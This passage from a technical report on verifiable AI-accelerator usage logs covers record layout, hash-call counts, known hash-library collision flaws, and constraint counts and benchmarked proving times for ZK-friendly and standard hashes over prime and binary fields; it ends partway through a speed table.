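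| Poseidon | 3 elements, 762 bits | 8 full, 57 partial | x⁵ | 254-bit prime |
| Poseidon, Goldilocks | 12 elements, 768 bits | 8 full, 22 partial | x⁷ | 64-bit prime |
| Poseidon2, BabyBear | 16 elements, 496 bits | 8 full, 13 partial | x⁷ | 31-bit prime |
| Poseidon2, KoalaBear | 16 elements, 496 bits | 8 full, 20 partial | x³ | 31-bit prime |

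## Laying out the record and counting the hash calls

A log specification must fix the bytes that go into the hash as exactly as it fixes the hash itself. The length of a record determines how many hash calls each link of the chain takes, and an ambiguous format may let an owner show two different histories for the same digest. A record of 31 bytes suits most of the hashes described so far. It holds 248 bits, and every 248-bit number is smaller than BN254's 254-bit prime, so the whole record always fits into one field element. One possible layout is:

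| Field | Bytes | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 3 | 32 years at one record a minute |
| Time, in seconds since 1970 | 4 | Dates up to 2106 |
| Operation count, in millions | 8 | 58 years at 10¹⁶ operations a second |
| Random secret number | 16 | 2¹²⁸ possible values |

Petrie and Aarne allow 12 bytes for a count of single operations, and counting in millions reduces this to eight. The secret number stops a verifier from testing likely counts against the digest.

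Each field keeps its position and length even when there is no value to record. If lengths could vary, a count of 1 followed by a time of 23 would look the same as a count of 12 followed by a time of 3.

The chip's identity never changes, so it can go into the starting value d₀ instead of every record. The chip computes d₀ by hashing a short header that contains its identifier, the format version, and the exact hash function and parameters. This ties the chain to one interpretation of its bytes, so an owner cannot later claim that the chip used an older layout in which the same bytes meant something else.

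A log that has both a chain and a tree needs domain separation, with a different label for each kind of hash. About one digest in 48 is small enough to pass for a 31-byte record, so without labels an owner could sometimes present a tree node as a chain link with a meaningless count. In Poseidon, the label goes into the capacity and needs no extra hash calls. The Rust library documented in Docs.rs' *Crate dusk_poseidon* requires the caller to choose a label for each hash, with one for nodes that join four digests and another for general data. With SHA-256 and Keccak, the chip can put a one-byte label in front of the input. MiMC has no room for a label when it handles a link in one call, so the designer has to use different round constants for each purpose.

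### Hash calls per link

SHA-256 processes data in 64-byte blocks and adds at least nine bytes of padding. A 31-byte record and a 32-byte previous digest add up to 63 bytes, so the padding spills into a second block and each link takes two calls to the compression function.

A record of 23 bytes, or 22 if there is also a label, would need only one compression. Halving the length of the secret number would save eight bytes, but an attacker with enough hardware could then try all 2⁶⁴ possible values.

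SHA3-256 absorbs up to 136 bytes per permutation, so a link takes one permutation and leaves about 70 bytes free. A designer could also log memory traffic and data moved between chips in that space without another permutation.

The record and the previous digest fill the two rate elements of Poseidon or Rescue-Prime with a three-element state, so each link in the chain takes one permutation. MiMC-7 also takes one call, with the previous digest as the key. MiMCSponge absorbs one element at a time, so it takes two permutations.

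With smaller primes, the record may not fit beside the previous digest. Over BabyBear, the digest occupies eight of the 16 elements in the usual Poseidon2 state, which leaves eight for the record. Those eight elements have about 2²⁴⁷·³ possible values, slightly fewer than the 2²⁴⁸ that a 31-byte record can take, so the designer would have to remove a byte from the secret number or use the 24-element state. Over Goldilocks, the record fits into four elements and a link takes one call.

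These counts include padding for SHA-256 and Keccak but assume none for the algebraic hashes. Keccak's padding can be as short as four bits, so it rarely forces an extra permutation, but an algebraic sponge has to add a whole field element. *To Pad or Not to Pad?* (Lefevre, Marhuenda Beltrán and Mennink, 2025) points out that this forces an extra permutation for half of all messages when the rate is two elements. A log link's two elements already fill the rate, so padding would always force an extra permutation and double the number of calls.

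The log needs no padding because every link has the same length. Lefevre and colleagues describe an interface for such cases, SAFE (Sponge API for Field Elements). The user declares in advance how many elements the sponge will absorb and squeeze, and SAFE hashes this pattern into the capacity, the hidden part of the state. For messages of varying length, they propose marking the end with a simple, non-cryptographic scrambling of the capacity. This avoids the extra permutation and lowers the proven security limit by a factor of only seven.

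### Proving a 90-day total

An accelerator that writes one record a minute produces 129,600 records in 90 days, or about 4 megabytes. Ten thousand accelerators produce 1.296 billion records. Each accelerator makes only one or two hash calls a minute, so its hashing speed hardly matters. The prover may have to repeat all of those calls at once, but the number it must repeat depends on how the log stores the counts.

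The most direct method is to store each minute's count, recompute the whole chain inside the proof, and add up the counts. For one accelerator, that takes 129,600 Poseidon calls or 259,200 SHA-256 compressions. The proof can also check each step, including that sequence numbers rise by one and timestamps never decrease. Hourly records would cut the number of links to 2,160, but the log would no longer show what happened within each hour.

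A Merkle tree makes a single record much easier to open. A tree with 17 levels holds up to 131,072 records, so the path from a record to the root takes 18 Poseidon calls, one for the record and one for each level. With SHA-256 it takes 35 compressions, one for the record and two for each level, because two 32-byte digests fill a block and the padding needs another. In Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, proving that one randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a chain, while their tree needed 3 kilobytes.

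The tree doesn't save any hash calls for a total, since every record contributes to it. Recomputing the tree takes one call for each record and one for each of 129,599 pairings, about twice as many as the chain. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to annotate a tree with attributes of its events, so that a logger can prove it has returned every event that matches a search. A chip could similarly store a subtotal in every node, so that the root contains the total.

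Putting a running total in each record has much the same effect and is simpler. Instead of logging 12, 30 and 7, the chip in the toy example would log 12, 42 and 49. The usage between any two records is then the difference between their totals, which can be calculated without the records in between.

Suppose the verifier holds two digests that the chip signed, one at the start of the period and one at the end. The owner proves that it knows a record and previous digest that hash to each signed digest, and that the count in the second record exceeds the count in the first by no more than X. This takes two Poseidon calls or four SHA-256 compressions per accelerator, however many records lie between the two. If each period's closing record is also the next period's opening record, every minute is counted.

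If the verifier holds only a signed tree root from the end of the period, the owner has to show that both records belong to the tree, which takes at most 36 Poseidon calls.

| What the owner proves | Poseidon calls, one accelerator | SHA-256 compressions, one accelerator | Poseidon calls, 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every link of the chain, with counts added up | 129,600 | 259,200 | 1.296 billion |
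| The whole tree, with counts added up | 259,199 | 388,798 | 2.59 billion |
| One record in the tree, without a total | 18 | 35 | 180,000 |
| Difference in running total, with one signed tree root | 36 | 70 | 360,000 |
| Difference in running total, with two signed digests | 2 | 4 | 20,000 |

The running total cuts the number of Poseidon calls by a factor of 3,600 with a tree root and 64,800 with two signed digests. Keccak needs the same number of calls as Poseidon in each row. A verifier who wants daily totals can collect 91 signed digests, one at the start of the period and one at the end of each day, and the owner needs 91 Poseidon calls. The running total saves far more calls than shortening the record could, and it makes the number of constraints per call much less important.

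The method works only if the running total never falls. A counter reset doesn't affect the other records in a per-minute log, because each count is independent. But suppose a chip that logs a running total records 12 and 42, then restarts from zero and records 7 and 25. Subtracting the first count from the last gives 13, although the chip did 55 units of work after the first record. The log that Petrie and Aarne describe would have this problem, because its counter restarts at zero for each new session. O'Gara and colleagues instead recommend a monotonic counter for quantities such as the total number of operations a chip has ever performed. If resets are unavoidable, the owner can open the first and last records of every session. Sequence numbers that continue across sessions then show that none is missing.

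The counter must also be accurate. Monfared and colleagues found forgeable counters on current GPUs, and counters like these would undermine any of the designs. But a proof of every link could at least include a check that the running total never drops, while a proof that opens two records leaves that check entirely to the chip.

Finally, the closing digest must be the latest one. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures*, which documents the logging software Trillian, gives two reasons for signing a tree root. The signature protects the root from tampering in transit, and it commits the signer to that root, so the signer can't deny misbehaviour. Neither protection prevents a rollback, in which the owner presents an old digest as the final one. If that digest is from day 60, the proof will be valid but will omit a month of work, so the verifier still needs a fresh signature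 over the current digest and a random number.

A chip that meets all these conditions could hash and sign its running total on request, without keeping a chain. The chain is still useful if the total raises suspicions, because the verifier can then ask about a particular day and the owner cannot invent an answer. The two signed digests do not prove by themselves that the second history extends the first. To prove this with a chain, the owner has to go through every link in between, while a tree requires a number of hashes that grows only with the number of levels.

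### Inputs that share a digest

A strong hash does not help if the log format turns two different records into the same input. GitHub's *Poseidon V1 variable-length input collision via implicit zero-padding* (2026) describes such a flaw in soroban-poseidon, a Rust library for smart contracts on the Stellar blockchain. The flaw was published in March 2026 as vulnerability CVE-2026-32129. When given fewer inputs than the sponge's rate could hold, the library left the unused positions at zero. Hashing one number therefore gave the same digest as hashing that number followed by a zero.

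In a usage log, this flaw could turn a missing measurement into a measurement of zero. Suppose a sponge with a rate of three elements hashes the previous digest, the total number of operations and the number of training operations. The format lets a chip leave out the last value if its training meter is off. With a previous digest of 39 and a total of 12, the two cases look like this:

| What happened | Inputs | State before the permutation |
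|---|---|---|
| Training meter off | 39, 12 | 0, 39, 12, 0 |
| Training meter on, no training | 39, 12, 0 | 0, 39, 12, 0 |

The states are identical, so the digests are too. An owner who trained a model with the meter off could show a record with a training count of zero and give a valid zero-knowledge proof of it. The collision does not depend on a weakness in the permutation, and the owner can find it without any computation.

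Version 25.0.1 of the library fixes the problem by rejecting any input that does not fill the rate. GitHub advises users who cannot upgrade to choose a state with exactly one more element than the number of inputs, or to switch to the library's implementation of Poseidon2. That implementation stores the number of inputs, multiplied by 2⁶⁴, in the capacity, so the first state in the table would begin with 2 × 2⁶⁴ and the second with 3 × 2⁶⁴.

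The chain in the 31-byte format avoids the flaw because every link has exactly two inputs and fills a three-element state. A tree leaf contains only the record, so it should use a two-element state or include a fixed second input.

GitHub's *Plonky3* (2026) describes a related flaw in a toolkit for building proof systems. When the last block of a message was incomplete, the toolkit's sponge left the unused positions as they were after the previous permutation. Anyone who could calculate one of those leftover values could append it to the message without changing the digest. A log's owner has all the records and could do this easily. The added value would look random, which would be suspicious in an operation count but normal in a secret number.

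GitHub rated the flaw low severity. The function is safe when the number of inputs is fixed in advance, so the developers kept it for that use and added a second sponge for other messages. The new sponge fills an incomplete block with a 1 and then zeros. If the block is already full, the sponge adds 1 to a hidden element instead, which saves a permutation.

### Values that do not fit the field

A 32-byte record would create a different ambiguity, because there are about five times as many 32-byte strings as elements in BN254's field. If software silently reduces each string modulo p, five or six different records correspond to every field element and therefore share a digest. A 31-byte record is always smaller than p, so this cannot happen. SHA-256 digests are also 32 bytes long, so a proof over BN254 has to split each one into two elements.

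The proof must also establish where one field of the record ends and the next begins. If the first byte of the record is the most significant, the operation count and the secret number contribute this to the field element:

count × 2¹²⁸ + secret

If the proof didn't check that the secret number is below 2¹²⁸, a dishonest prover could lower the count by 1,000 and add 1,000 × 2¹²⁸ to the secret number without changing the field element, and therefore the digest. The proof needs a range check on every value in each record it opens. The simplest kind represents each of the 248 bits separately, so opening two records instead of 129,600 also saves much of this work.

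Packing can also lose data. GitHub's *Plonky3 MultiField32Challenger* (2026) reports a flaw in the component that derives a proof's random challenges by hashing earlier parts of the proof. The software divided 254 by 64 to count the 64-bit pieces in a BN254 element and rounded down to three, which cover only 192 bits, so it ignored the top 62 bits of every digest. An attacker could replace a digest with one that differed only in those bits without changing the challenges. The developers fixed this in versions 0.4.3 and 0.5.3. The same rounding error in a log would drop the first seven bytes of a 31-byte record, which hold the sequence number and the time. The owner could then change both without affecting the digest.

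### Mismatched constants

An honest log can look false if it is written with one Poseidon library and checked with another. In *Production Round-Constant Selection for Poseidon-128 over BN254*, Porter-Aylor reports that two widely used libraries, circomlib and arkworks, give different digests even when both use Poseidon over BN254 with the same state size, exponent and number of rounds, because their round constants and MDS matrices differ. He traces the difference in constants to how each library uses the output of the constant generator. In partial rounds, he says, circomlib takes values for every element, while arkworks skips those that do not enter the S-box. His preprint is unfinished, with a test value still incomplete, so a designer should check this explanation against the code of the versions in use.

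Byte order can cause the same kind of failure. According to Porter-Aylor, circomlib puts the least significant byte first and arkworks puts the most significant byte first by default. If a chip follows one convention and a verifier follows the other, none of their digests will match.

His remedy is to treat one published table of constants and one matrix as fixed, store copies with the software, and reject inputs larger than the prime. His team also compares its implementation with circomlib on about 1,000 inputs whenever the code changes, which has caught two errors. For a log, the specification should include complete sample records with their expected digests, so that the chip's designers can test the format before they build the constants into silicon, where a software update cannot correct them.

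## Estimating proving cost over prime fields

The usual way to estimate how long a proof will take is to count its constraints. Groth16 and many other proof systems use a format called a rank-1 constraint system (R1CS). Each constraint has the form A × B = C, where A, B and C are weighted sums of values that the prover knows. Additions, multiplications by fixed constants and even whole MDS matrices need no constraints of their own, because the prover can fold them into the sums of a neighbouring constraint, so only multiplications of two of the prover's values add to the count. According to Grassi and colleagues, the work of generating a proof in this format is directly proportional to the number of constraints.

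### Counting MiMC, Rescue and Poseidon

Each S-box in Poseidon over BN254 raises an element to the fifth power, which takes three constraints: x² = x × x, x⁴ = x² × x² and x⁵ = x⁴ × x. The three-element version has 81 S-boxes, so a call takes 243 constraints. Grassi and colleagues get the same number from a general formula. Their test circuit in the libsnark library had 276, presumably because the software left some linear steps as separate constraints.

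MiMC-7 uses seventh powers, which take four multiplications each (x², x⁴, x⁶ and x⁷). *BenX* (Campa, De Cnudde and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. With 91 rounds, a call takes 364 constraints. The additions in the Miyaguchi–Preneel mode are linear, so they add no constraints. MiMCSponge's 220 rounds of fifth powers take 660 constraints.

Each round of Rescue has three roots and three powers. The proof checks each root rather than computing it, so a root takes three constraints, the same as a power. That makes 18 constraints per round, or 288 for Rescue's 16 rounds and 252 for Rescue-Prime's 14. The Rescue figure matches one calculation by Grassi and colleagues, who give 8,640 constraints for a Merkle path of 30 levels, or 288 per level. Another table in their paper lists 268 for the same version, which does not match 16 rounds of 18 constraints.

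Rescue-Prime thus needs only nine more constraints than Poseidon. The roots that greatly slow it down on an ordinary processor have little effect on this count.

### Counting Keccak and SHA-256

For the standard hashes, the count goes bit by bit, with one constraint for each XOR or AND of two unknown bits. Flipping a bit is free, because 1 − b is linear, and so is moving it, because the next constraint can simply refer to a different bit. One round of Keccak then comes to 6,400 constraints:

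| Step | Operations | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Parity of each of the 320 columns, with four XORs per column | 1,280 |
| θ | XOR of the two parities that affect each column | 320 |
| θ | XOR of the result into each of the 1,600 bits | 1,600 |
| ρ and π | Moving bits | 0 |
| χ | One AND and one XOR for each bit | 3,200 |
| ι | XOR with a known constant | 0 |

The 24 rounds take 153,600 constraints. Vocdoni's *keccak256-circom*, a published circuit for Ethereum's version of Keccak, needs about 150,848, or 2% fewer. Polyhedra's *New speed record in proving Keccak* gives a higher figure of 185,856. Per round, Polyhedra counts 64 constraints for ι and 4,480 for θ, the number needed if the prover XORs both parities into every bit separately instead of combining them once per column.

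SHA-256 is also difficult to prove because it adds 32-bit words. In a large prime field, the prover can add several words in one step, but the sum does not wrap around at 2³², and the next rotation needs the individual bits of the wrapped result. The prover therefore supplies the bits of the result and the carry, proves that each is 0 or 1, and uses one more constraint to prove that they represent the right sum. With four-bit words, for example, 13 + 9 = 22. The prover supplies the result 6 as the bits 0110 and a carry of 1, and the proof checks that 13 + 9 = 6 + 16 × 1.

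In each step of SHA-256, the new a is a sum of seven words. The carry can be as high as 6, so it takes three bits. The addition therefore needs 32 + 3 + 1 = 36 constraints. The new e is a sum of six words and also needs 36. Ch takes one constraint per bit, since it equals g + e × (f − g), and Maj takes two. Σ₀ and Σ₁ each take two constraints per bit, because they XOR three bits at every position.

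| Part of SHA-256 | Constraints each time | Times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ₀ and Σ₁ | 128 | 64 | 8,192 |
| Ch | 32 | 64 | 2,048 |
| Maj | 64 | 64 | 4,096 |
| Additions for the new a and e | 72 | 64 | 4,608 |
| One new word of the message schedule | 150 | 48 | 7,200 |
| Adding the old chaining value | 34 | 8 | 272 |

The schedule's figure is slightly lower than that for three full sets of operations because σ₀ and σ₁ each shift one copy of the word, which leaves only two bits to combine in some positions. The estimate totals 26,416 constraints per compression. Grassi and colleagues cite two published totals for a 30-level Merkle path, 826,020 and 762,000 constraints. The estimate falls between the corresponding per-level figures of 27,534 and 25,400.

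### Totals for the 90-day log

Multiplying by the number of calls gives the totals for one accelerator that writes a record every minute. The last column is for the running-total design, in which the owner opens only the records behind two signed digests.

| Hash | Constraints per call | Calls per link | All 129,600 links | Two opened records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | 243 | 1 | 31.5 million | 486 |
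| Rescue-Prime | 252 | 1 | 32.7 million | 504 |
| Rescue | 288 | 1 | 37.3 million | 576 |
| MiMC-7 | 364 | 1 | 47.2 million | 728 |
| MiMCSponge | 660 | 2 | 171 million | 2,640 |
| SHA-256 | 26,416 | 2 | 6.85 billion | 105,664 |
| Keccak | 153,600 | 1 | 19.9 billion | 307,200 |

Per link, SHA-256 needs 217 times as many constraints as Poseidon, and Keccak needs 632 times as many. But the proof must also check that each value in the record is in range, which takes another 248 constraints per record if it handles every bit separately. This more than doubles the Poseidon total, from 243 to 491 per link, but barely changes the totals for SHA-256 and Keccak. The ratios therefore fall to about 108 for SHA-256 and 313 for Keccak. A designer who wants a faster Poseidon proof should optimize the range checks before the hash.

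According to Vocdoni, Rapidsnark, a fast Groth16 prover, takes 7 seconds to prove 1.1 million constraints on 8 processors and under two minutes to prove 128 million on 64. On the larger machine, the whole Poseidon chain with its range checks (64 million constraints) would fit into one proof. The SHA-256 chain would need 54 proofs of the maximum size, taking nearly two hours, and the Keccak chain would need 156, taking about five hours. Opening two SHA-256 records takes a tenth as many constraints as the 7-second proof.

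### Where constraint counts mislead

Constraint counts are a good guide only for systems that count operations as R1CS does. In the standard form of PLONK, another widely used proof system, each gate has two inputs, so the additions in an MDS matrix require extra gates. By Grassi and colleagues' formula, proving one call of three-element Poseidon takes 21,450 multiplications of elliptic-curve points. For the same hash over the same field, they describe a version of PLONK with wider gates, each shaped to fit a Poseidon round, that would need only 910. *PVMark* (2025), a scheme for proving that a text carries a language model's watermark, includes MiMC and Poseidon circuits in R1CS and in halo2, a variant of PLONK. It attributes halo2's smaller circuits and better efficiency to such custom gates and to lookups.

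Many newer systems, including the STARK family and Plonky3, describe a computation as a trace table. Each row holds the values at one step, and a fixed set of equations links each row to the next. Grassi and colleagues estimate the cost as roughly the number of cells multiplied by the degree of the equations. The number of equations has little effect. Three-element Poseidon fits into 27 rows and 3 columns, or 81 cells, one for each S-box. The fifth power needs no cells for its intermediate steps but raises the degree of the equations to five.

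Implementers can lower the constraint degree by adding a helper cell that splits a high power into two lower ones. The Plonky3 circuits that Campa and colleagues measured keep the degree at three in this way. Over KoalaBear, Poseidon2 with 16 elements has 148 S-boxes. These are cubes and need one cell each, which together with the 16 inputs makes 164 cells. Over BabyBear it has 141 S-boxes, but these are seventh powers and need two cells each, for a total of 298 cells with the inputs. In batches of 2¹⁵ (32,768) permutations, the BabyBear version took 1.7 times as long to prove, although it has fewer S-boxes. Over KoalaBear, the older Poseidon has as many cells as Poseidon2 but took 20% longer, so the cell count does not account for all of the proving work.

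*Kecccak implementations*, a set of design notes, describes a table for Keccak with one round per row and about 2,000 columns, including 1,600 for the bits of the state. The 24 rounds fill around 48,000 cells, nearly 300 times as many as Poseidon2 over KoalaBear. However, these cells contain only zeros and ones. According to the notes, proof systems based on elliptic curves can commit to such columns with very little computation, so the cell count overstates the work of proving Keccak in those systems. In hash-based proof systems over prime fields, committing to a bit generally takes as much work as committing to any other field element.

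Lookup arguments change the constraint counts again. The prover shows that a set of values appears together in a precomputed table, such as one that lists the XOR of every pair of 8-bit numbers. One lookup then replaces eight XOR constraints. Rotations now add work, because a rotated word has to be cut into new 8-bit pieces, but Polyhedra estimates that Keccak would still shrink from 185,856 constraints to about 27,264, plus the lookups. It adds that this version might be no faster, since the lookups could take more time than they save. Polyhedra was promoting a rival prover, so it had a reason to be pessimistic, but it is right that lookups add work for the prover.

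SHA-256 benefits more from this technique. Zcash's *16-bit table chip for SHA-256* uses a table that pairs each number with a "spread" copy, in which a 0 separates neighbouring bits, so 1011 becomes 01000101. If the prover adds three spread numbers, each two-bit slot of the sum contains the number of ones at that position, from 0 to 3. The lower bit is the XOR of the three bits, and the upper bit is their majority. A single addition and a few lookups can therefore compute Σ₀, Σ₁ or Maj on many bits at once. Aztec, which develops a privacy-focused network on Ethereum, also uses lookups and a spread form in its SHA-256 circuit.

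A count for one field is a poor guide to the count for another. A 31-bit proof system normally uses a 31-bit version of Poseidon. It can also prove the 254-bit version, but it has to build every large multiplication out of small ones. It splits each number into 20 pieces of about 13 bits, because with larger pieces the sum of the products could wrap around. Multiplying two numbers the long way then takes 400 products, and one Poseidon call would need around 97,000, more than the two SHA-256 compressions in a link. Better methods reduce that figure, but a chip with the 254-bit version in its circuitry still gives up most of the benefit of a small-field prover. Provers can handle SHA-256 and Keccak over any prime with broadly similar amounts of work, because both hashes operate on bits, which are 0 or 1 in every field.

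### Measured proving times

The clearest comparison is *Benchmark Hash in SNARK*, which timed Keccak and Poseidon2 in Plonky3 under the same settings, over KoalaBear and on four threads of an Intel i9-13900K with 64 GB of memory. In the batch labelled 2¹⁵ permutations, Poseidon2 took 35 milliseconds and 53 MB, while Keccak took 23 seconds and 21.2 GB. The true gap in speed is a little smaller than the ratio of these times, because the number of rows in the prover's table must be a power of two, which leaves room for a third more Keccak permutations than the label indicates. The benchmark's throughput figures, which include those extra permutations, are 942,000 permutations a second for Poseidon2 and 1,900 for Keccak, a ratio of about 500 to 1.

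A chain of 129,600 links just fits into the batch of 2¹⁷. Poseidon2 proved that batch in 0.16 seconds, but Keccak ran out of memory, so the owner would have to split the log. Two parts would be enough, at 42 GB each, but three smaller ones need only 21 GB each and take less time in total. Applied to the whole log, the measurements give roughly these times on the same desktop computer:

| What the owner proves | Calls | Poseidon2 | Keccak |
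|---|---|---|---|
| Two records from each of 10,000 accelerators | 20,000 | 0.035 seconds, 53 MB | 11 seconds, 11 GB |
| Every link, one accelerator | 129,600 | 0.16 seconds, 184 MB | 69 seconds, 21 GB |
| Every link, 10,000 accelerators | 1.296 billion | 28 minutes, 1.4 GB | 8 days, 21 GB |

These times cover only the permutations. The benchmark hashed a fixed input, so a real log proof would also have to link the digests and check the counters. A KoalaBear record would have to shrink from 31 bytes to 30 to fit. The settings fall somewhat short of 128-bit security, so the speeds are a little optimistic by the benchmark's own account. Each batch produces a separate proof of 2 to 5 MB.

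That comparison omits SHA-256. The nearest substitute is BLAKE3, a newer hash that also adds, rotates and XORs 32-bit words. Plonky3 proved 15,900 BLAKE3 permutations a second, about a sixtieth of its rate for Poseidon2. More recently, *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) reported a binary-field system that proved BLAKE3, SHA-256 and Keccak 16 to 38 times faster than Plonky3 did. Combined with that system's SHA-256 rate, this range implies that Plonky3 proves between 10,600 and 24,600 SHA-256 compressions a second on the 12 performance cores of an Apple M4 Max. At that speed, the 259,200 compressions in one accelerator's log would take 11 to 24 seconds, a light load for an owner to run once every 90 days.

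The advantage is much smaller for a single short message, because every proof has a fixed overhead. Grassi and colleagues saw this even with Poseidon, using libsnark on an Intel i7-8700. Going from three elements to five increased the number of constraints by 59% but the proving time by only 34%, from 43 to 58 milliseconds.

The Ethereum Foundation's client-side proving benchmark tests such small proofs on an Apple M1 with 16 GB of memory. *Benchmarks Report* (2026) records that in the first quarter of 2026, the Expander system took 543 milliseconds to prove a SHA-256 hash of 2,048 bytes and 3.9 milliseconds to prove a Poseidon hash of 16 elements. The times differ by a factor of 139, but the inputs also differ greatly in size. The SHA-256 message fills 33 blocks, whereas 16 elements of 31 bits hold only 62 bytes. This mismatch also affects the memory figures, though it cannot explain all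 of the gap in Plonky2, which used 9.42 GB for SHA-256 and 4.7 MB for Poseidon.

Spartan2, which relies on elliptic curves, proved the 33-block SHA-256 message in 523 milliseconds using 1.91 GB of memory. The running-total design opens two records, which takes only four compressions, so a laptop could prove them in about half a second or less. The choice of proving software can matter more than the choice of hash. Miden, a virtual machine that proves the execution of ordinary programs, took 35.6 seconds and 11.1 GB for the same SHA-256 message. Groth16 has the smallest proofs, at about 1 KB, but the prover must first store setup files of 21.3 MB for Poseidon, 592 MB for SHA-256 or 1.25 GB for Keccak.

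Memory was also the first obstacle in a study of much larger proofs. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured six provers, most of them on Nvidia A100 GPUs, as they proved that AI models had run or trained as declared. No single operation took most of the time across the provers. Committing to data and opening those commitments took between 1.6% and 5.5% of the time in one system, while in another the commitments alone took 56%. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion parameters needed more memory than a 40 GB card has, but took 327 seconds on an 80 GB card. That is about 2,000 times as long as a desktop processor takes to prove every Poseidon2 permutation in an accelerator's 90-day log.

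Xia and colleagues also timed Poseidon2 and BLAKE3 as hashes that a prover uses internally. Many provers hash their own working data to commit to it, and they can use a fast standard hash for this whichever hash the log uses. Speeding up this internal hashing does not reduce the number of constraints or cells that the log's hash requires.

Some of the fastest results come from systems that would not suit a confidential log. Seven of the 15 systems in *Benchmarks Report* lack the zero-knowledge property, so their proofs could leak the records, and six offer only 96 to 100 bits of security. *PVMark* puts BN254 at about 100 bits. Only ProveKit and Ligetron combine zero knowledge, 128-bit security and resistance to quantum computers. Ligetron took about 5 seconds for the 2,048-byte SHA-256 message and 0.4 seconds for 16 elements with Poseidon2. Each element is 254 bits long, so the SHA-256 message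 was about four times as large, and Poseidon2 was only about three times as fast per byte.

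## Proving SHA-256 and Keccak over binary fields

Proving SHA-256 and Keccak over a prime field is inefficient mainly because every bit takes up a whole field element and most XORs require a multiplication. A binary field avoids both problems. The smallest binary field has two elements, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0, so addition is XOR and multiplication is AND. *The Small-Field Turn in Succinct Proofs* (Skatharoudis, 2026) describes a general move over the past five years from 256-bit fields to smaller ones, of which the two-element field is the extreme case.

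*Succinct Arguments over Towers of Binary Fields* (Diamond and Posen, 2023) presented the proof system now known as Binius. Its main advance was committing to single bits with no "embedding overhead", so each bit takes up one bit of space. Its successor, Binius64, works on 64-bit words and is designed for speed on ordinary processors.

### Counting the ANDs

One round of Keccak takes 6,400 constraints over a prime field. Over the two-element field, the θ step needs none, because each new bit is a sum of 11 old ones and the prover can fold that sum into the next constraint. The χ step replaces a bit a with a + (1 + b) × c, where b and c are the next two bits in the row. If s is the new bit, one constraint covers the whole step:

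(1 + b) × c = s + a

For example, the first bit of the row 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 has b = 0 and c = 1. The left side is 1, so s must be 0, as in the earlier example of χ.

| Step | Constraints over a prime field | Constraints over a binary field |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 3,200 | 0 |
| ρ and π | 0 | 0 |
| χ | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| ι | 0 | 0 |
| One round | 6,400 | 1,600 |
| All 24 rounds | 153,600 | 38,400 |

SHA-256 saves much less by this count. Its XORs no longer need constraints, and Ch and Maj take one AND per bit, but each carry in its additions also takes an AND. Adding two 32-bit words takes 31 ANDs, since the last carry is discarded. Each of the 64 steps has seven such additions, so with Ch and Maj it takes 281 ANDs. With the message schedule and the final additions, a compression takes about 22,700 ANDs, only 14% fewer than the 26,416 constraints over a prime field.

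The larger reduction is in the amount of data the prover commits to. A 31-bit proof system that spreads Keccak over 48,000 cells commits to about 190 kilobytes per permutation, while the binary version commits to 38,400 bits, or 4.8 kilobytes.

Moving to a binary field also reverses which of the two standard hashes has the larger circuit. Over a prime field, a Keccak link in the log needs almost three times as many constraints as a SHA-256 link. Over a binary field, the Keccak link needs 38,400 ANDs, while the two compressions in a SHA-256 link need about 45,400.

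Range checks, which more than doubled the constraint count for a Poseidon link, are also unnecessary. Every committed value is a bit, so a 64-bit counter can only hold a 64-bit number. Adding the counter to a running sum takes 63 ANDs.

### From the circuit to the proof

*Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) describes one of the fastest provers of this kind, which handles large batches of the same hash function. The prover starts from the circuit, as a list of constraints like the one above, and runs the hash to fill in every bit. It then packs the bits into elements of a larger binary field, where each element is a string of 128 bits and addition is still XOR. The 38,400 bits of a Keccak permutation fit into 300 elements.

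The prover must commit to these elements before the verifier reveals which checks it will make. It uses an error-correcting code to encode them as a longer sequence, so that changing one element changes a large part of the sequence. It then hashes the sequence into a Merkle tree and sends the root. Flock and Setty's BinarySpartan both use a commitment scheme called Ligerito for this.

Next, the prover must show that every constraint holds. The verifier multiplies each constraint's error by a weight built from random challenges and checks that the sum is zero. Without the weights, two errors of 1 would cancel out. With four constraints and two challenges, r₁ and r₂, the third constraint's weight is r₁ × (1 + r₂). If that constraint alone fails, the verifier misses the error only when r₁ is 0 or r₂ is 1. The chance of this is three in four if the challenges are single bits, and about 1 in 2¹²⁷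 if they are 128 bits long. *Sable* (2026), a paper on a proof system for language models, notes that for this reason every small-field system draws its challenges from a larger extension of its field.

Even the weighted sum has billions of terms for a long log, so the verifier has the prover compute the sum and checks the result with the sum-check protocol. The protocol works in any field, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with integers modulo 101. Suppose the prover has committed to four counts, 12, 30, 7 and 0, and claims they add up to 49.

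1. The prover sends the subtotals of the two halves, 42 and 7. The verifier checks that they add up to 49.
2. The two subtotals define a straight line that passes through 42 at position 0 and 7 at position 1. The verifier picks a random position, say 3, where the line has the value −63, or 38 modulo 101. This is the new claim.
3. The prover folds the two halves together in the same way. The pair 12 and 7 becomes 98 at position 3, and the pair 30 and 0 becomes 41. It sends both, and the verifier checks that they add up to 38.
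4. The verifier picks another position, say 5, on the line through 98 and 41. The value there is 15.

The table has now been reduced to a single number, which the verifier checks against the commitment. A prover who falsely claimed a total of 20 would have to send false subtotals, such as 13 and 7. The line through these subtotals meets the true line at only one position. Unless the verifier happens to pick that position, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. Each round halves the table, so 8 billion bits take 33 rounds.

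Flock runs the protocol twice. The first run, the zerocheck, shows that every AND is correct. The second, the lincheck, shows that the inputs to those ANDs are the right sums of committed bits, which covers all the XORs and rotations. Finally, the prover opens the commitment at a few random positions of the Merkle tree to confirm the numbers left over from both runs. Diamond and Posen's "ring-switching" technique connects these claims about single bits to the 128-bit elements the bits are packed into.

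### Speed on the log

The table gives the speeds reported for three setups and what they imply for the 90-day log of 10,000 accelerators, which has 1.296 billion links.

| Prover and hardware | SHA-256 per second | Keccak per second | Whole log, SHA-256 | Whole log, Keccak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock, one core of an Apple M4 Max | 42,100 | 30,700 | 17 hours | 12 hours |
| Flock port, Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU | not reported | 83,800 | not reported | 4.3 hours |
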